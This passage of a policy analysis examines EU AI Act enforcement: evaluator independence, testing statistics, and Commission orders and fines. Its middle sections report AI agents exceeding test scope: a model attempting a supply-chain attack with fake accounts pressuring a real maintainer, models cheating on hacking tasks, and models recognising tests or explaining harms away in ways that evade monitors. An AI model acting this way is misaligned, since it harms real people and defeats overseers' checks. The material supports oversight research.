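When the Commission assesses whether an expert is independent, Article 3 of the Evaluation Regulation requires it to take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

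None of these automatically excludes a candidate. The Commission weighs them and can appoint the expert only if it concludes that the expert is independent, as the Act requires.

Contracts with other providers matter because a tester paid by a competitor might gain from a harsh result. The 12-month period is a minimum, so the Commission can look further back.

The reason for considering earlier appointments is less clear, since working for the Commission doesn't tie a tester to any AI company. The concern may be that a tester who relies on repeat work from the Commission would hesitate to report that a model was safe. But an earlier appointment is also evidence of competence, and the Regulation doesn't specify whether it should count for or against a candidate.

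Every appointed expert must also make the same declaration of interests as panel members. The Commission designed that declaration for individuals. If it appoints a firm, the Regulation does not specify whether the owners, the managers or each tester must complete the declaration.

### Two invented candidates

Suppose the Commission wants to test the hacking skills of a model made by Company A, which competes with Company B. A university group and a private testing firm are both interested in running the test.

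| Factor | University group | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and management | Public university | Owned and run by its founders |
| Personnel | One professor works for Company B one day a week | One founder left Company B three years ago |
| Resources | Uses free credits from Company A | Has its own servers |
| Earlier appointments | None | Evaluated another model for the Commission last year |
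| Contracts in the last 12 months | The agreement on credits with Company A and the professor's contract with Company B | Company A paid it €300,000 for testing ten months ago |

The university group has current ties to both companies, although it looks more independent at first. These ties are fairly easy to remove. The professor could stay out of the evaluation, and the Commission could pay for the group's computing so that it doesn't need the credits. The credits agreement would still count as a recent contract, but the Commission could reasonably decide that it was too minor to matter.

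The firm has no current tie to Company A, but the Commission must consider the payment because it falls within the 12 months. The payment matters more if the firm is small, since €300,000 is 5 per cent of a €6 million turnover but half of a €600,000 one. The Commission should also ask whether the firm hopes for another contract and whether it tested the same model, in which case it would be checking its own work. If the firm depended heavily on Company A or had tested this model before, the Commission should choose someone else.

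If the evaluation began three months later, the payment would be 13 months old. The Commission would no longer have to consider it, though it still could. The firm's reasons to please Company A would be much the same as before, so the Commission shouldn't treat 12 months as a safe limit.

### Confidentiality and security

An appointed expert may see a model's weights, its source code or unpublished flaws in its safeguards. Experts must therefore commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission. The duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties also applies to them and continues after their work ends. Like the authorities, they may collect only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

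Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or can use somebody else's. This helps small university groups, which could work in a secure room belonging to the Commission or the provider. Secrecy may still put off academics, who build their careers on publications and might be unable to publish what they find.

The independence requirement lasts only as long as the appointment, so an expert could finish testing a model and join its developer the following week. The same Regulation is stricter with outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file on a provider's behalf. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation. A similar duty for appointed experts would help the Commission notice if testers regularly moved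 to the companies they had tested, though it would not stop them from changing jobs.

### Objections and dismissal

A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes that an appointed expert doesn't meet the conditions in Article 92(2), which include expertise as well as independence. The Regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, and doesn't expressly require the Commission to reply. Providers therefore can't use objections to delay an evaluation, but an unsuitable expert could see a provider's secrets before the Commission has dealt with the objection.

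The Commission may end an appointment when:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence;
- the expert fails to maintain adequate measures to protect confidential information;
- a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the conditions.

The provider thus has to meet a much higher standard of proof than serious doubt. The list also omits false declarations. If the Commission itself discovers an old contract that the expert failed to declare, the expert's circumstances have not changed and no provider has objected, so nothing on the list applies. The Commission could probably still dismiss the expert because Article 92(2) requires independence, but its case would be stronger if the list covered false declarations.

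The rule on providers' objections also seems to contain a drafting error. Article 3(6)(c) refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4, which deals with data protection and security, but providers submit their observations under paragraph 5. The rule could never apply if read literally. A court would almost certainly read it as referring to paragraph 5, because no other reading makes sense, and the Commission could correct the number.

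### Why good testers often have ties to AI companies

Because developers controlled access to their models, many of the people with the most experience testing them gained it by working for or with AI companies.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, for its members' links to the industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between employers. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties can give testers a motive to be lenient, but they don't prove that any result was wrong. METR, which Bak-Coleman also discusses, was open about the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic, which a tester who only wanted to please the company probably would not have been.

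According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the Forum, which published its own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

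To illustrate these gaps, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives the shares to a sibling and starts a testing organisation. A parent who also invested in the company funds the organisation through their charity. During the evaluation, the sibling offers the founder a well-paid job.

Under the Commission's rules, the declaration of interests should show the founder's recent job and the parent's investment, and the old employment contract would count in the independence test if it had ended within 12 months. But the declaration doesn't cover siblings, and Article 3 doesn't mention job offers. The Commission would have to rely on the experts' general duty to remain independent throughout the appointment, and it might never learn of the offer.

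Bak-Coleman also warns that a tester may go easy on a company to be invited back. The Commission's powers reduce this pressure because a company must admit an appointed expert whether or not it likes the expert. But a tester that also works with companies voluntarily could still lose future invitations after a critical report.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy would be a longer cooling-off period between working for an AI company and testing for the Commission. A two-year period would exclude the hypothetical testing firm, but it would also exclude many people with recent experience of unreleased models, in a field where methods can go out of date within months.

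The Commission could instead rotate testers so that nobody deals with the same company for long. Each new tester would need time to learn the company's systems, and rotation requires enough qualified people to take turns.

The Commission could also appoint several testers with different ties. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit multiple organisations and let them report where they disagree. If the Commission did the same, a provider would find it harder to challenge a result that two unconnected teams had reached separately. However, this would cost more and give more people access to the company's secrets.

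The Commission could also have people with industry experience design the tasks, and scientists without industry ties run the tests and grade the results. This would draw on industry experience while limiting the influence of those with a conflict of interest, although a biased designer could still make the tasks too easy.

The EU could pay testers enough that they wouldn't need money from AI companies. They might then depend on the Commission, but it doesn't sell models and has less to gain from a favourable result.

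The Commission should decide how independent an expert must be based on how it will use the results. For an early look at a possible danger, it could reasonably accept a very skilled tester with a minor, declared tie to a provider. For a test that might support a fine, it should be stricter or have a second team repeat the work.

### External evaluators hired by providers

External evaluators and appointed experts may run the same tests, but the evaluators work for the provider, which normally pays them, while the experts work for the Commission.

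The AI Office has begun to set out what it expects of external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the risk area, be able to test for it, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

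The participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. On 21 October, the AI Office published a report with its answers. It says that its views may change as the field develops. A scoring system would let the Office distinguish between degrees of independence, but the Office should set a minimum for each criterion so that great skill cannot make up for a serious conflict of interest.

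These requirements won't apply to appointed experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly excluded them and the scientific panel. Still, the appointed experts and providers' external evaluators will probably overlap, because the same organisations have the necessary skills. When a provider hires an external evaluator, the contract counts against that evaluator if the Commission later considers appointing it. As more providers follow the Code of Practice and use outside testers, the Commission will find fewer experienced testers without recent contracts.

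The growth of embedded evaluation could make this worse. This approach gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's for an extended period. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leading AI companies committed to it in September 2026. Apollo, which also tests models, welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

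Under the Forum's letter, embedded evaluators could not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. The letter seems to allow a company to pay for the evaluation itself, so an evaluator could meet the Forum's conditions and still have a contract that the Commission must weigh under Article 3.

The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks whether evaluators should have cooling-off periods, whether they should rotate, and what they should be free to publish. It also asks who could grade evaluators, suggesting the AI Office as one possibility, and how to judge experience covered by confidentiality agreements. The Commission will also face this last question when it appoints experts, because much of the most relevant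 testing experience is confidential.

### What the AI Office has bought

The AI Office has already hired outside help through a tender called *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total budget as €9,080,000, and SamuelK lists the budget for each of the six lots:

| Lot | Budget | Contractors, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
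| Cyber offence | €2 million | |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | |

According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors for the five risk areas hold workshops to determine how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They add existing public tests to the AI Office's methods and develop new tests that only the Commission may use. They brief the Commission on new developments and carry out complex evaluations on request, including uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help.

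Private tests are valuable because developers can't train their models on the questions. But the contractors who write the tests know the questions, so their independence matters even if they never test a model for the Commission. A contractor who later advised an AI company could reveal what the Commission looks for, even unintentionally.

The known winners of these tenders have more relevant expertise than the consultants who, according to SamuelK, usually win them. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that the same consultants keep winning and that they know the paperwork but not AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), by the nonprofit's staff, says the group will spend three years on threat models, tests and assessments of advanced models. Technopolis is a consultancy, but its partners include the Dutch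 research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and its work runs until the end of 2028.

Some of these specialists also work for other governments. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, lists a £63,542.92 contract for SaferAI to review how Britain's AI Security Institute assesses risks. The UK awarded it without competition, citing technical reasons. These contracts show how few organisations can do this work, though government contracts don't compromise a tester's independence from AI companies.

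The tender money comes to about €3 million a year if all the contracts last three years, and it has to pay for research, software and briefings as well as testing. The AI Office therefore can't use these contracts to test every advanced model in depth.

Winning a lot in the 2025 tender doesn't make a contractor an appointed expert. If the AI Office's staff use a contractor's tools to test a model, the Commission is carrying out the evaluation itself. If the contractor tests the model on the Commission's behalf under Article 92, the Commission must appoint it and apply the independence test. The Commission could probably rely on the 2025 tender without holding a new one, since the Evaluation Regulation allows experts to be selected through public procurement and the tender notice mentions evaluations under Article 92. The Commission had announced no such appointment by early December 2026,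 and its account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November mentions only preparatory discussions about evaluations.

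## What a regulator's tests can establish

Testers who have access to a model must still answer questions about it with results that would hold up in a legal decision. Neither the AI Act nor the Evaluation Regulation prescribes a method. Without a published evaluation, the best guides to what one could show are the Code of Practice and the experience of other testers, especially the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

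### From a question to a finding

To test whether a model could help criminals break into company networks, a regulator needs to specify the attacker, the target and the amount of help. For example, it could test whether someone with ordinary IT training could use the model to take over the network of a medium-sized company with standard defences.

The testers then need a threshold, such as a full takeover in at least two of ten attempts on any of five simulated networks. They should set it before the first run, or the provider could argue that they chose it to fit the result. Under the Code of Practice, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can check a provider against these, but it would need its own threshold if it thought they were too lax.

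The tasks must resemble the danger and be solvable. A human specialist should complete each one first, because a regulator learns nothing about a model from its failure at an impossible task. UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026. According to Cyber Daily, it had misconfigured some of its hacking tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

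Next, the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the resources of likely criminals and the expected use of the model. The testers might give the model more computing time, better tools, further training, or software that lets it work through a task as an agent. These changes can have a large effect on the results. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they solved, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

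Allowing a model repeated attempts also raises its score. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts has a 41 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. Which figure best reflects the danger depends on the threat. Twenty attempts are realistic if a criminal can try again unnoticed, but if the first failure alerts the victim, the 10 per cent figure is closer.

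When a test asks a model to retrieve a secret file, testers can easily see whether it succeeded, but it may have done so by finding a copy they left accessible by mistake. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Testers therefore also have to check how the model succeeded, and with thousands of long transcripts they usually need another model to do most of the reading.

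Finally, the testers must judge what the score means for the product people use. Under the Code, signatories should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available to users. If a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. That chance falls to 14 per cent if the provider closes the account after the third attempt, a difference that testers would miss if they measured only the filter.

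### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, the test establishes that it can do so under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't, because it may have refused, deliberately underperformed, or had poor tools or too little computing time.

A model's failure on a test is more informative if testers rule out explanations other than a lack of skill. They can check that another model with the skill passes the same test, raise the computing budget until the tested model's score stops improving, and train that model briefly on similar tasks. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill, although a later tester with better tools could prove them wrong.

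In a compliance case, testers who get a model to perform a task can expose poor testing by the provider. Suppose a company reported that its model completed 5 per cent of a set of cyberattacks, and the AI Office's testers then got the same version to complete 60 per cent. The company's figure was too low, but this alone doesn't prove a breach, because the duty is to use state-of-the-art methods and the testers may have used tools that didn't exist when the company ran its tests. The Commission would have to show that better methods were already available.

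A test that finds no breach can't prove compliance. The AI Office can say that it found no breach with the methods and budget it used, and it should word its findings that narrowly, because a company could advertise anything broader as official approval.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. One success on a realistic task could be enough if the concern is what the model can do. If the concern is how the model behaves, for example whether it attacks strangers' computers, a single occurrence shows that the behaviour is possible, but the Commission would also need to know roughly how often it happens and under what conditions.

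### How many runs it takes to find rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 runs.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate p of a behaviour that never appears in n test runs. The testers solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of not seeing the behaviour. For small p, the answer is about 3/n.

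| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Upper limit on the rate if nothing happens (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 3 in 10,000 |

Even 3,000 test runs without an incident may not be reassuring, because they don't rule out an incident rate just under one in 1,000. If customers give an agent a million tasks a day, that rate would mean almost 1,000 incidents daily.

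The minimum speed that the Commission can set in an access decision limits how rare a behaviour its tests can detect. At two million tokens per run and 50,000 tokens per second, 3,000 runs take about 33 hours and cost €30,000, assuming a price of €5 per million tokens. To rule out behaviour that occurs more than once in 100,000 runs, the testers would need 300,000 runs. These would take 139 days at the same speed and cost €3 million, about as much as the AI Office's technical assistance contracts cost in a year.

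Testers can save money by creating situations that make misbehaviour more likely. If a frustrating task raises the rate from one run in 1,000 to one in 20, about 60 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. The testers would then know that it exists and what provokes it, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The provider's own records are a better source than a regulator's tests for how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including records from tests and training. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

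Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts, more runs than any outside tester could produce. If each incident involved a single run, the rate was one in 47,000, and an outside test of 5,000 similar runs would have had about a 10 per cent chance of producing one. But a search of records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

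### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but advanced models sometimes notice that they are in a test. A model may then behave better than usual because it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse because it takes its surroundings for a simulation and treats the people it could harm as fictional.

Running more recognisable tests won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only when a model sees no sign of a test. Such a model would pass all 10,000 tests, and the upper limit of three in 10,000 on its rate of misbehaviour would apply only to recognisable tests.

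Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The Commission's testers should expect the same. They should at least report how often a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and give less weight to good behaviour in the runs where it did.

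### The UK institute's study of its own incident

A test that went wrong in July 2026 gave UK AISI unusually good evidence on these problems. Testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems.

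Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate under the same conditions could easily be from about 11 to 35 per cent.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and introduces a study of why the model did this.

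During the attack, the model's reasoning had referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work into a summary, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack, replaced its misleading language, and added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer. They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels of evidence, for a total of 225 runs per model.

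After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the five, the gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on the question. Still, if a provider showed the AI Office thousands of correct answers about what an agent is allowed to do, those answers would be weak evidence of what it does in the middle of a long task.

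Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. It also cited the year, 2026, as evidence of a synthetic world. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

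This kind of reasoning can also defeat a provider's monitoring. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. When the AI Office asks providers how they monitor their models, it should therefore ask whether their monitors check a model's actions independently of the model's explanations.

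In the second part of the study, eight models worked on 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Its reasoning seldom mentioned a test of its conduct (2% of runs examined) |
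| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Its reasoning called the tool results fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 153 runs ended early because the model reached its text limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Its reasoning called the tool results fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
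| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Mostly stopped because of practical obstacles |

Both observed rates were zero, but the true rates could be higher. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit is 1 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. But the runs repeated the same 100 challenges, so they weren't fully independent. If repetitions of a challenge always ended the same way, there would be only 100 separate observations, and the limit for both models would be 3 per cent.

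The models' reasons for not attacking matter more than the limits. GPT-5.5 has the lower limit, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring, but it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. The researchers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. The AI Office would have the same difficulty if a provider claimed that a new version had solved a problem.

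The study would need some changes before it could serve as a template for an enforcement case. Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, although it was one of the models under test. The Commission would do better to have another company's model classify the results and have people check a sample.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the environment simulated. They point out that models also mistake real use for a simulation, and OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. This is a good answer to a provider who dismisses a result because the model "knew" it was in a simulation. It is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, which was usually right about being in a simulation.

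### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular settings. Providers often update their models, and they can change a filter or give an agent new tools without retraining the model. An evaluation that takes three months may describe a product that no longer exists by the time the Commission writes its findings.

The AI Office can limit this problem by recording the exact version, settings and tools, and by keeping a small set of tasks to run again after an update. If the original success rate was 60 per cent, 200 new runs would measure the current rate to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to notice a large change in ability, but it would reveal almost nothing about behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

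Signatories of the Code have a similar system. They carry out lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as after a set amount of time or training compute, and a full risk assessment at least before release. They can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After an update, the AI Office could ask which parts the provider reused and why.

A test result obtained with a model's safeguards on can become outdated the day the provider changes them. A result obtained with the safeguards off stays valid for longer, because it depends mainly on the model itself. It is also more relevant if the provider publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

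Tests of released models also miss models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise in these internal models, long before a release. It adds that testing the final version couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

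### Embedded evaluations

In November 2026, the AI Office sought proposals on embedded evaluations, which could fill this gap. As the European Commission defines them, they give outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation. Despite the name, they aren't evaluations under Article 92, because the evaluators work under an agreement with the provider.

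Apollo Research identifies three weaknesses of testing a finished model, and embedding evaluators inside the company addresses them. They can examine models before release. They can check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. They can also study records of ordinary work, where a model has fewer cues that it might be under test.

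Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support about whether its models try to subvert its control over them:

- training didn't reward subversion;
- strong tests found no tendency towards it;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect reasoning about it.

An ordinary test provides evidence mainly about the second claim. To check the others, evaluators need access to training records, logs of internal use and the monitoring system.

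GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the AI Office cites as an example, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The AI Office has left such choices open and asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. It also asks how evaluators could widen an investigation after it has started, and who would settle disputes over widening it. Its other questions are when a provider may redact a report, and whether the report should indicate if the redactions affect its conclusions.

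The first projects are more limited than the AI Office's definition. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access" and the right to publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

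The right to describe those limits could help the AI Office, which can't assume that investigators saw everything in a four-month investigation. If Apollo Research reported that it couldn't read certain logs, the AI Office would know to ask OpenAI for them in its next request for information.

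## Corrective measures, fines and the provider's defence

If documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can order the provider to fix it under Article 93 of the AI Act, fine the provider under Article 101, or do both. The Commission can issue an order without showing fault, but it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach.

### What the Commission can order

Most of the measures in this table come from the European Commission's *Article 93* text. Interim measures come from the European Commission's Evaluation Regulation.

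| Measure | Conditions | Evaluation needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate | No |
| Order to reduce a systemic risk | Necessary and appropriate, with "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU | Yes |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate | Not expressly |
| Binding commitments | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them in a structured dialogue | No |
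| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | No |

The Act calls the orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with one. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. As with information requests, the provider has no right to this dialogue.

The Commission can order a provider to comply without first testing its model. If a provider hasn't published a summary of its training content, for example, the Commission can order it to under Article 53. But it can't use this kind of order to enforce Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider protected its model's weights badly, the Commission could fine it, restrict the model or accept commitments, but couldn't order it to comply. The omission may be an oversight, because a recital of the Act, reproduced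 by Springlex (2024), refers to enforcing "the obligations" in general. Even so, a court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to add to it.

Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation of its own, however strong the other evidence is. Suppose a company publishes tests showing that its model can help novices attack a power grid, and UK AISI confirms the result. The Commission would still have to evaluate the model before it could order better safeguards. It could do this fairly quickly by repeating the most important test, but would first have to consult the AI Board and get access to the model.

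Article 93 sets the fewest written conditions for the most drastic orders. It doesn't expressly require an evaluation, or even a breach, before the Commission takes a model off the market. This is useful in an emergency, when an evaluation might take too long. The main limits are the words "necessary and appropriate" and the general EU principle of proportionality, so the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model if a better filter would solve the problem. It also shouldn't use a restriction to avoid the evaluation required before it can order a provider to reduce a risk. If it allowed sales only with a particular safeguard, for instance, a court might well treat the restriction as such an order.

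The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling copies already in use. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can do both by closing the API. Products built on the model would then stop working, and Article 93 gives their makers no right to a warning. The Commission could reduce the damage by allowing these companies a few weeks to switch to another model.

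If the provider has published a model's weights, a withdrawal ends the official download, but a recall can't remove the copies on other people's computers. An order is therefore much more useful before such a model is released than after.

### Commitments instead of an order

During a structured dialogue under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a provider might promise to disconnect its test environments from the internet and let an outside specialist check them every three months.

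Christoph compares this procedure with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The Commission gets a remedy without first running an evaluation and avoids the political consequences of a fine, while the provider has a say in the remedy. Christoph thinks that substantive early commitments would show that enforcement can work without years of litigation, but that vague assurances would lead providers to conclude that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

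The Commission's options are less clear if the provider breaks its commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, but doesn't mention commitments the provider has offered. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act both expressly allow fines for breaking binding commitments. The Commission could argue that a broken commitment infringes the "relevant provisions" of the AI Act, but a court might disagree. The Commission could also use the Evaluation Regulation to reopen fining proceedings it had closed, but it might then have to prove the original breach. It should therefore keep its evidence even after accepting a good offer.

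The AI Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish proposed commitments or ask outsiders whether they would work, as it must in competition cases. The Commission could instead ask the scientific panel, which would provide an outside opinion while keeping technical details confidential.

### Interim measures in urgent cases

Under Article 5(3) of the Evaluation Regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

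Suppose that three days before a company is due to release a new model, a whistleblower sends the AI Office internal messages showing that the company skipped its safety assessment and that staff had seen the model write malware for shutting down water pumps. The messages suggest a breach of Article 55, and criminals could start using the model within days. The Commission could forbid the release without testing the model.

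If the provider had assessed the model properly and the danger became apparent only later, the Commission might not find even a prima facie breach. It would then have to use Article 93 to restrict the model. Interim measures are therefore better suited to cases of carelessness than to dangers nobody could have foreseen.

The Evaluation Regulation provides for interim measures only before proceedings open. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission orders them during proceedings and must set an end date, which it can extend. The Evaluation Regulation requires no end date and doesn't specify what happens to an interim measure once proceedings begin. The Commission should set a date anyway, because otherwise it could keep a model off the market indefinitely without proving a breach. Providers may also dispute whether the Commission could give itself the power to order such measures in an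 implementing regulation.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, adapted to their situation. An authority must give reasons for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to comment beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for this, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The conditions for interim measures closely follow the wording of this exception, so the Commission probably expects to impose them first and hear the provider afterwards.

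### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
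- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to its model for an evaluation.

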